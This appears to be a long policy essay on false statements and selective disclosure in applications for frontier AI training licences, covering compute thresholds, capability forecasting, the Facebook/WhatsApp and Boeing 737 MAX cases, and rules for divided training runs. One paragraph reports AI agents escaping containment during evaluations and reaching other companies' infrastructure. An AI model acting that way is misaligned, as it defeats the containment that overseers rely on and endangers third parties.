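# False statements and selective disclosure in frontier AI licence applications

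## What an applicant for a frontier AI licence would have to declare

A frontier AI licence would permit a developer to train an artificial intelligence model at or near the limit of current capabilities. The developer would apply to a national or international licensing body before starting training, and the body would approve or refuse the application. No authority issues such licences today. Supporters of licensing usually point to nuclear power stations and medicines, which need approval before anyone can run or sell them.

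The licensing body would get most of its information from the applicant. The developer knows what hardware it has, what its earlier models did and what its researchers expect of the next one, while the reviewer sees what the developer chose to write down. A licensing system therefore needs rules on which declarations (formal statements of fact or expectation) an applicant must make, when a declaration counts as misleading, and what happens to the company and the people behind a misleading one.

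### Training runs, compute and evaluations

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting text or code, and later at carrying out tasks. The whole computation, called a training run, begins with initial training on general data and continues through fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

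Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Many laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, covers a model above that threshold if users in the United States can access it and if it is either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. A later Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same threshold, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The data centres the 2024 bill covers have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run would pass 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

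Lawmakers could instead define frontier models by their capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines them as models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. But that benchmark changes as models improve, and nobody can apply it to a model that hasn't been trained yet. A developer can work out the number of training operations beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run, so a licence required before training would almost have to start from compute.

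Regulators ultimately care about capability, which developers measure with evaluations. These test what a model can do, above all whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In one form, red-teaming, testers attack the model to draw out harmful behaviour. Under the 2024 bill, results would have been measured against a baseline of how far a person could get towards such a threat without the model. None of these tests can be run before the model is trained. At that stage, the best available evidence about what the run will produce is the record of earlier and smaller models, which the applicant holds. A drug regulator is better placed because the substance under review already exists and the regulator can demand trial data on it.

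Reviewers would still depend on the applicant's word once a model is finished. Under the 2024 bill, the developer would run the government's evaluation itself and submit the results. Officials would grade them and could ask for further materials. Limited funding is part of the reason for arrangements like this. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic assessment (Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*).

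One reason to begin review before a model is built, rather than just before its release, is that the model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, these incidents all happened in testing, before any customer had the systems, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent them.

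### The contents of an application

No statute prescribes a form for a training licence. The six items below are inferred partly from what existing bills would require developers to report and partly from what a reviewer would need with no model to examine.

| Item | What the applicant would state | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute and hardware | Total operations, chips, data centres, dates | Fact for chips already in place; promise for the total it will not exceed |
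| Capability forecast | What the model will probably be able to do, and on what evidence | Forecast, resting on facts about earlier models |
| Evaluation plan | Which tests, at what points in the run, and which results would stop it | Promise |
| Safeguards | Measures against misuse and loss of control | Fact for measures in use; promise for the rest; forecast that they will work |
| Security | Protection of the weights against theft | Fact for present controls; promise for upgrades |
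| Past runs and incidents | Compute, test results and accidents of earlier models | Fact |

The third column matters because statements of fact, forecasts and promises can mislead in different ways. A statement of fact is true or false on the day someone signs it, and a record somewhere will usually show which. A forecast can be honest and wrong, and it misleads only if the applicant believed something else or had no basis for it. A promise that is later broken was dishonest from the start only if the applicant never meant to keep it.

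Developers' published safety commitments show how hard it is to use promises as evidence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its guardrails. Deciding whether that has happened takes judgement, and Anthropic would be the first to make that decision. The same sentence in a licence application would give a reviewer very little to check. An inspector could more easily find out whether a company had kept a specific promise, such as "We will stop the run if the model scores above 40% on this test, and we will run the test every two weeks."

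### Licensing in December 2026

No international licence for frontier AI exists, and no US statute requires permission to start a training run. The closest existing equivalent is a US review that is voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a review of up to 30 days, mainly of cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

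Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June. That same month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration approved this in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

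That seems a fair description for release, but not for training. The arrangement also lacks public rules on declarations, the part of a licence that matters most for honesty. The administration finished its framework in August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell what a developer must declare or what happens if the declaration is false. The information behind the Fable order did not come from a declaration either. Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model, but by Sexton's account the order came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. Neither Sexton nor HSF Kramer claims that Anthropic had hidden the flaw.

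Two bills come closer to a real licence. The 2024 Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with 90 days to review a model and the power to prohibit its deployment. It reached the Senate in the last weeks of that Congress and lapsed when the Congress ended. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the second bill in September 2026. According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), it would ban superintelligent systems and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had model review processes in place. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

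Press accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill differ on when a company would need federal approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), approval would come before deployment. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would also need authorisation to develop the models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all, with the agency's head entitled to complete access to a laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure. On the latter two accounts, the bill would create a training licence in the full sense. In early November it was still in committee.

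More proposals have followed since October. Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework, not yet a bill, that would make AI companies obtain a federal charter much as national banks do. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). By contrast, Anthropic has circulated a draft that would require no licence and would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

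The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, relies on outside audits, incident reports and an emergency power to suspend a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is now rewriting it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump, who has resisted broad oversight of AI, remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new legislation uncertain, and a law requiring a licence to train a model looks further off than one on audits or incidents.

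There are international calls for frontier AI controls, but no treaty. On 23 September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council to have frontier AI licensed as nuclear power is (Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). A day earlier the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists other ideas from the same General Assembly, including a UN convention (Türkiye) and a framework convention (Singapore). In October two commentators suggested that middle powers could make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits before deployment (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). The General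 Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

The case against licensing is serious, and Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting before release, concedes much of it: developers release models every few months while agencies can take years, heavy requirements may keep competitors out, and giving the executive power over releases invites political interference. Others would accept weaker measures, such as the confidential notice to a regulator that the legal scholar Federico Fusco prefers. Licensing based on declarations also delays honest applicants and lets dishonest ones through if nobody catches the false declarations.

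### An invented applicant and five ways to mislead

Suppose a licence is compulsory above 10^26 operations, and a developer, Company X, plans to train a new model in two parts. The first part uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and the second continues from the first part's weights and uses another 0.5 × 10^26. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, 30% over the threshold.

Company X has an annual turnover of $60 billion, so it brings in as much as the testing body's $15 million yearly budget in a little over two hours. It stands to gain $500 million from a misstatement that gets it past the licensing body, and it has a 20% chance of being caught. These last two figures are assumptions, but the gain is not unreasonably large. If a 90-day review delayed a model that would have raised turnover by 3.4%, the company would lose about $500 million in sales.

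The simplest way for Company X to mislead the licensing body would be to state something false. It might declare 50,000 chips when it has 80,000, or say that no earlier model ever escaped a test environment when one did. Delivery notes or incident logs would show that the statement was false, so this kind of deception is the easiest to punish.

Dishonesty is much harder to prove in an understated forecast. For example, Company X's researchers might expect the new model to find and exploit software flaws without help, while the application predicts "moderate gains in coding". The prediction is not false when filed, because the model does not exist yet. It is dishonest because the company believed otherwise, and the evidence of that belief is in internal documents. Once the training run is over, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company lied or was honestly surprised.

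Company X might also file no application, treating the two parts as separate projects, each comfortably below 10^26, and giving the correct figure for each if anyone asks. In this case, the divided run, every number is accurate, but the company misleads by stating or implying that there are two runs.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose Company X ran twenty tests of whether an earlier model could help with biological weapons, three went badly, and the application reports only the other seventeen. Lawyers call this a half-truth, a statement that is literally correct but misleading because of what it leaves out. If Company X had said nothing about biological tests and nobody had asked, that would be a pure omission, which many legal systems treat more leniently. The wording of the application form therefore partly determines which omissions count against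 an applicant.

The last kind is a statement that was true when Company X made it and no longer is. Suppose the company applies in good faith for a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Four months into the run, the results are good, spare chips become available, and the team decides to continue to 2 × 10^26. Unless the licence requires the holder to correct its declarations, the company has broken no rule on honesty, but the run taking place is larger than the one the licensing body approved.

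## Asking for capability forecasts that can later be checked

An understated capability forecast, such as Company X's "moderate gains in coding", is the hardest misstatement in a licence application to prove, because it may be an honest mistake. The company's researchers may have made a careful estimate that turned out wrong, or a careless one that smaller experiments would have corrected. Or they may have expected the model to be good at hacking and kept quiet so that the reviewer would approve the run. The application and the model look the same in all three cases.

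To punish strategic applicants without punishing honest ones, the licensing body has to show what the company believed when it filed. The size of a forecast's error is some evidence of this, provided the body knows how accurate an honest forecast can be. A large error would be strong evidence of carelessness or dishonesty if developers could predict test scores to within a point or two, but no evidence if they could not predict scores at all. Research from 2025 and 2026 places their accuracy between these extremes, though little of it covers the dangerous capabilities that licences are about.

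### How well developers can predict what a model will do

Developers can predict a model's loss well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text on average, and it falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so a developer can train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger one. Individual abilities develop less smoothly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, abrupt transitions during training break this kind of extrapolation.

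Researchers have disagreed about how much of this abruptness is real. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes two 2022 papers that concluded that small models do not reveal what large ones will be able to do, and later papers that attributed this result to the choice of metric. A metric that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can jump from zero even though the model has been improving steadily. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts how OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's average result on a coding test in 2023 by extrapolating from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. But results on single problems did not always improve with scale, and a licensing body would often care more about one dangerous task than about an average.

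Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such predictions can be extrapolated. They took Pythia, a family of public models, and predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute on school mathematics problems, using only results from models trained with less. The predictions were useful when the largest of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable below that. When they allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem, the minimum rose to about a thirtieth.

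These models are tiny by licensing standards. The largest used about 2 × 10^22 operations, several thousand times less than 10^26, so the rule of a hundredth may not hold at the frontier. If it does, Company X has little excuse for a wild guess, because a hundredth of its planned 1.3 × 10^26 operations is 1.3 × 10^24, and a company of its size has very probably trained larger models already. By the end of the first part of the run, it would also have a model trained with 62% of the total compute. Its forecast for the second part should then be much better than its original one, so there is good reason to require a new forecast at that point.

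Forecast errors remain large even with good data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best models at a given time, using 38 models whose results were already known. The typical error ranged from 8 to about 20 percentage points, depending on the method. The best method used a model's release date rather than its training compute, which is awkward for a licence based on compute. Only a few models in the sample counted as frontier models, so these error figures are rough. Still, they suggest that an applicant could lower its honest estimate by ten points and nobody could tell from the result.

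A scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, edit files and try again, can change a score by much more than ten points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% for models with simple scaffolds and 87% for models with strong ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, their forecasts were 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into building good scaffolds for hacking, so the 66% forecast may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could reach.

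A capability forecast means little if it doesn't name the tools the model will use. Company X could honestly forecast a low score while expecting its customers to get a higher one with other tools. The application form would have to specify the scaffold, the number of attempts and the spending per task, or ask for the best score the company's own staff expect to reach.

Later training adds more uncertainty to forecasts. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning after the initial phase often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar compute can differ widely. Pimpale and colleagues left this later training out of their compute figures and warned that their forecasts might be too low because newer models spend extra computing time on each answer.

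An applicant could quite believably make a low forecast honestly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls new capabilities difficult to predict "even for developers", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes more than a decade in which experts kept underestimating AI systems even after earlier ones had surprised them. An applicant could cite that history in its defence. I would give this defence less weight each year, since a forecaster who knows that people in the field usually guess too low ought to guess higher.

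Even the outcome of a forecast can be uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after release. A forecast that a model will not have an ability can look correct for months because the tests missed it.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

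Because evidence from outcomes is so weak, a regulator will usually need evidence from inside the company. The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, used such evidence to establish that Facebook had misled it about a technical ability.

In August 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp. One concern was that combining the two networks would strengthen Facebook's position. Facebook stated in its notification form, and again in reply to a written question, that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. According to *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, Facebook explained that one service identified people by a Facebook ID and the other by a phone number. Third parties told the Commission otherwise. The Commission accepted Facebook's statement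 and cleared the merger on 3 October 2014.

The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* describes how the matter came to light. On 30 June 2016, Facebook itself sent the Commission a paper about planned product improvements that relied on a form of user matching "not widely available in 2014", which suggests that it was available to some people then. Four weeks later the Commission demanded an explanation, and in August it received internal documents. That same month, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook profiles.

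The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017. *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (European Commission, 2017) reported that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Facebook maintained that the errors were not intentional (Fortune, 2017), but it admitted negligence and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017), did not plan to appeal. The merger stood. In 2014 the Commission had also assessed it on the assumption that matching was possible, and had found no problem.

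Under EU merger rules, the Commission can fine companies for negligent misstatements as well as intentional ones, so it did not have to decide whether Facebook had been careless or strategic. It only had to show that the statement was wrong and that staff knew enough to get it right. The same standard would greatly help a licensing body. But Facebook's statement was easier to check than a capability forecast, because it concerned what its engineers could do at the time. Even so, the fine came 33 months after the notification, and a training run would have finished long before then.

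### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's statement to its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was true when the company made it. One FAA group decided whether the 737 MAX, a new version of an older airliner, was airworthy. A separate group, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots would need. Boeing wanted this group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, at much greater cost to the airlines Boeing hoped to sell to.

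The aircraft had a new flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing later widened MCAS's speed range from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which covers nearly all flight, including takeoff and landing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which Boeing admitted these facts, the company told the airworthiness group, but not the training group, about the change.

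The training group provisionally set Level B in August 2016. That November Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who led the team responsible for informing the group, saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Either could still have corrected the record. Instead, a week later, the pilot proposed that the FAA delete MCAS from its training report, saying the system worked outside normal flying conditions. He repeated the request in January. The final report, in July 2017, required only Level B and left MCAS out.

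Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. Paul Cassell, the lawyer for some of the victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that an honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes. Cassell represented one side of the dispute, but the families did establish in court that the dead were victims of Boeing's crime.

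In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to postpone prosecution in return for $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families and $243.6 million was a fine. The fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors also charged the chief technical pilot with fraud, but a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Juries don't give reasons, but his message, which may have looked like a confession to the prosecutors, included the word "unknowingly".

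The case against the company lasted four more years. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. After the change of administration, the Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In the replacement deal of May 2025, Boeing agreed to pay $444.5 million into a victims' fund and a new $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

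O'Connor allowed the dismissal in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court rejected the families' bid on 31 March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and refused in May to rehear the appeals (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing paid a great deal of money but was not convicted of deceiving the FAA.

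One group of officials knew about the wider range of MCAS, and this later counted in Boeing's favour when the Department decided against an independent monitor. To avoid part of this problem, a licensing body should keep a single file for each licence, and telling an official something should not count as disclosure until it is in that file. The applicant should also have to update its forecast when its own staff learn that it is wrong.

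### Point estimates, ranges and probabilities

The form could ask for a point estimate, such as "the model will score 40% on this test with these tools", which anyone could compare with the result. But nearly every point estimate is wrong by some amount, and a single number doesn't show how large an error the applicant expected. With typical errors of 8 percentage points or more, a body that punished small misses would mostly punish honest applicants.

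A forecast is better given as a range with a stated confidence level. If Company X states that it is 90% confident of a score between 30% and 55%, it should have to explain a score of 80%. An applicant could easily cheat by making the range so wide that no score falls outside it, so the licensing body should judge the width of the range as well as its accuracy.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives a good procedure for scoring ranges. He trained very small language models and used an earlier internal sign to predict when each would learn to continue a pattern that had already appeared in the text. For each model he gave a range meant to be right 90% of the time. He then froze the rule, published it with a time stamp and applied it once to each of two new sets of ten runs. The ranges held in all ten runs of the first set and nine of the second. He also trained models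 that could not acquire the ability, to count false alarms. In one setting the simplest rule gave a false alarm on all ten of these, while a rule combining two signs gave none.

This is a single-author preprint about toy models, and the warning typically came about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, so it would not help before a run starts. A licensing body could still copy the procedure by having the applicant deposit its forecast and the scoring method in advance and allowing no changes to either afterwards.

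For dangerous abilities, I think the best question is how likely the model is to cross a named threshold. An answer might be "a 10% chance that the model can break into a simulated company network without help". Such forecasts can only be checked as a set, since a 10% event still happens one time in ten.

### Ten thresholds at 10%

Suppose Company X gives a 10% probability to each of ten thresholds, and the model crosses five. If the 10% figures were right, the company should have expected one crossing. If the thresholds are also independent, meaning that crossing one makes no other more likely, the chance of exactly *k* crossings is

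C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* thresholds from ten. For five crossings this gives 252 × 0.00001 × 0.59, or about 0.15%. Adding the chances of six to ten crossings brings the total to 0.16%, roughly one in 600.

That looks damning mostly because it assumes independence. A model that turns out better than expected at programming will probably be better than expected at hacking too. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single factor, something like general ability, explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

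Suppose the uncertainty about each threshold has two normally distributed parts, one from the model's general ability and one specific to that threshold. Each threshold still has a 10% chance of being crossed.

| Share of uncertainty due to general ability | Chance of five or more crossings |
|---|---|
| None (independent thresholds) | 0.16% |
| Half | about 6% |
| 80% | about 9% |
| All (the thresholds stand or fall together) | 10% |

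At 80%, a body that treated five crossings as proof of lying would wrongly condemn about one honest applicant in eleven. I wouldn't rely on the exact number, because the 80% figure describes differences among existing models, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about one future model. But even with moderate dependence, a busy regulator would fairly often see what would otherwise be a one-in-600 event. Choosing thresholds from very different fields would help somewhat.

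The calculation also assumes that 10% was the right probability. An honest company might have believed 10% when the true figure was 30%. If the thresholds were independent, it would see five or more crossings about 15% of the time. A bad result is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong than that the company was dishonest.

A record over several models is more informative than a longer list of thresholds for one. If each run had a 9% chance of five or more crossings and the runs were independent, three such results in a row would happen by luck about 0.07% of the time. The runs wouldn't be independent, because a company may carry the same mistaken method from one to the next. But an honest forecaster would raise its estimates after the first surprise, and a company that had not done so by the third would need a good explanation. But building such a record could take years.

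Applicants might also protect themselves by putting 50% on everything. If five out of ten thresholds were then crossed, the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated but be useless. The remedy is to require stricter safeguards or extra tests for any dangerous ability that the applicant considers likely. Company X would then have a reason not to overstate the risk, and the scoring would give it a reason not to understate it.

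### Internal forecasts and investor documents

A licensing body can use scores to decide whom to investigate, but evidence of what the company believed will mostly come from documents, as it did with Facebook and Boeing. The body could require each applicant to submit every forecast of the model's abilities that it gave its board, its investors or the people who approved the computing budget during the previous year, and to explain any difference from the forecast in the application. A company about to spend a large sum on a training run has presumably given someone such a forecast.

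Investor documents need careful reading, because companies exaggerate to investors. If Company X promises investors a model that can replace junior engineers but tells the reviewer to expect "moderate gains in coding", the reviewer may have received the more honest forecast. Internal forecasts are better evidence, but staff may write less down if they know a regulator will read it. Legal protection for honest forecasts would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

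Even with these weaknesses, I would make the document requirement compulsory, because it gives the licensing body a question of fact to investigate. Two years later, the body would find it hard to establish whether the researchers sincerely expected moderate gains, but far easier to establish whether a forecast predicting much larger gains existed on the filing date and whether the company handed it over.

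## Counting training compute when a run is divided

The rule for counting training compute determines whether Company X owes the licensing body a declaration. The company could argue that it doesn't need a licence because neither part of its run (0.8 and 0.5 × 10^26 operations) passes the threshold. If the law doesn't define a single run, the company may be right, and then it has hidden nothing. Questions about the honesty of a forecast arise only if the company applies for a licence.

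A developer can divide a training run in several ways. It may stop training and continue months later, or leave more of the work to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It may have an affiliate train part of the model, perhaps in a country where the licensing body has no powers, or start from weights that someone else has published. Developers usually do these things for ordinary reasons. A careful developer pauses a run to test the model, and a small company tunes a published model because it can't afford to train its own. A counting rule has to cover developers that divide a run to avoid needing a licence, without making all the others apply for one.

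### How existing texts add up the parts

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined what happens when a developer takes a model below the threshold and trains it further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, left it unclear whether the extra compute counted. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a fine-tuning rule, but on their reading it applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26. Company X's starting model is at 0.8 × 10^26, so the rule would not have applied even though further training brought the total to 1.3 × 10^26.

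The state's next attempt, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, closed that gap. It requires safety disclosures rather than a licence. It counts compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, so Company X's total is 1.3 × 10^26. SB 53 also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so Company X is covered from the first day if it planned both parts from the start. Otherwise, it passes the threshold 40% of the way through the second part.

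SB 53 works less well if an affiliate trains the second part, because the law combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Under a literal reading, the finished model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations but neither company has itself exceeded it, and the law's duties fall on companies. A court might disregard the division between the companies, but the drafters could have settled the question by using the same wording for compute as for revenue.

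The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's formula but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed. The second part of Company X's run may not qualify, because it changes the model's weights rather than its deployment, and the model isn't yet a frontier model when that part begins. The extra compute would still count as fine-tuning or as a continuation of the original run, but the company could dispute both labels. The bill would give an official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for modifications, which could settle the matter. The bill also has the same gap on affiliates as California's formula.

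The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the clearest rule for a single developer. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large initial training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. Company X's first part is already eight times the EU threshold of 10^25, so the example tests the EU's counting method only if that method is applied to a threshold of 10^26.

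The guidelines have a different rule for an independent company that modifies someone else's model, which normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, that is about 0.27 × 10^26. A company that added 0.5 × 10^26 would therefore be responsible. One that added 0.26 × 10^26 would not, even though the total would be 1.06 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos prefer a limit of 15%, applied to the combined compute of all tuning. They derive it from a published scaling law in which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement that is clearly not noise.

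| Counting rule, applied to a threshold of 10^26 | Company X trains both parts | Someone else trains the second part |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | 1.3 × 10^26, covered | The model passes the threshold, but neither company does |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably covered, depending on how the second part is classified | Unclear |
| European Commission | 1.3 × 10^26, covered | Covered, because 0.5 is 62.5% of 0.8 |
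| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.3 × 10^26, covered | Covered, because 62.5% exceeds 15% |

The one-third and 15% limits mainly protect small companies. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original compute. Company X doesn't need this protection when it continues training its own model, so an exemption for small modifications should apply only to outsiders. The law should also treat affiliates and contractual partners as one developer, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends.

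### Synthetic data, failed runs and teacher models

Adding the parts of a run together leaves open whether to count the compute developers spend on producing training data, on abandoned runs, and on distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't mention any of these.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, test the model, train a teacher model, or run experiments that helped only because people learned from them. An abandoned run whose weights nobody reuses would probably count as such an experiment.

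Casper and colleagues would count much more, including teachers and abandoned branches, because a narrow count encourages developers to move work into whatever is exempt. They object to the approach of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would leave out discarded branches. Their example of a narrow count is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million, they say, excluded the teacher. They would exempt free resources published by others, and also work done only to reduce risks, so that testing doesn't push a developer over the threshold. But they suggest that a developer should count anything it released within about the previous six months. Otherwise Company X could publish its 0.8 × 10^26 model and then treat it as a free resource.

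A discarded run adds nothing to the final model's abilities, so counting it towards the threshold would require licences for some models that are no more capable than exempt ones. But a reviewer who isn't told about the run can't check that it was really discarded. The licensing body could leave discarded runs out of the total but still require developers to list them in the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose for every estimate and exemption.

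Teacher models are less of a problem for a training licence than for a law that applies at release. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. Under a training licence, the teacher would need approval even if it were never released. The loophole remains if the teacher belongs to another company or was trained abroad. For these cases, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every model whose teacher passed the threshold.

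Estimates also leave room for error. The EU guidelines let a developer multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and their average utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve. One of the guidelines' examples uses chips capable of 989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation. With 50,000 such chips, the first part of Company X's run would take about 37 days and the second about 23. The number of chips and the dates are easy to establish, but utilisation is harder, and entering 38% instead of 50% would lower the total from 1.3 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations.

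The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer honestly judges it to be within 30% of the reported figure. Company X's true total is exactly 30% above 1.0 × 10^26, so a reported figure of 1.0 × 10^26 would be just inside the margin and not above the threshold. The margin makes sense for an estimate made before training, but a licensing body should require an application whenever the upper end of the estimated range passes the threshold. It should also ask for the utilisation measured on earlier runs, which inspectors can compare with other records.

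### Rules against division in other fields

Legislators have dealt with divided transactions for decades. Some rules depend on why someone divided a transaction, and others depend on the total of its parts. The choice affects what the authority must prove and which honest people the rule catches.

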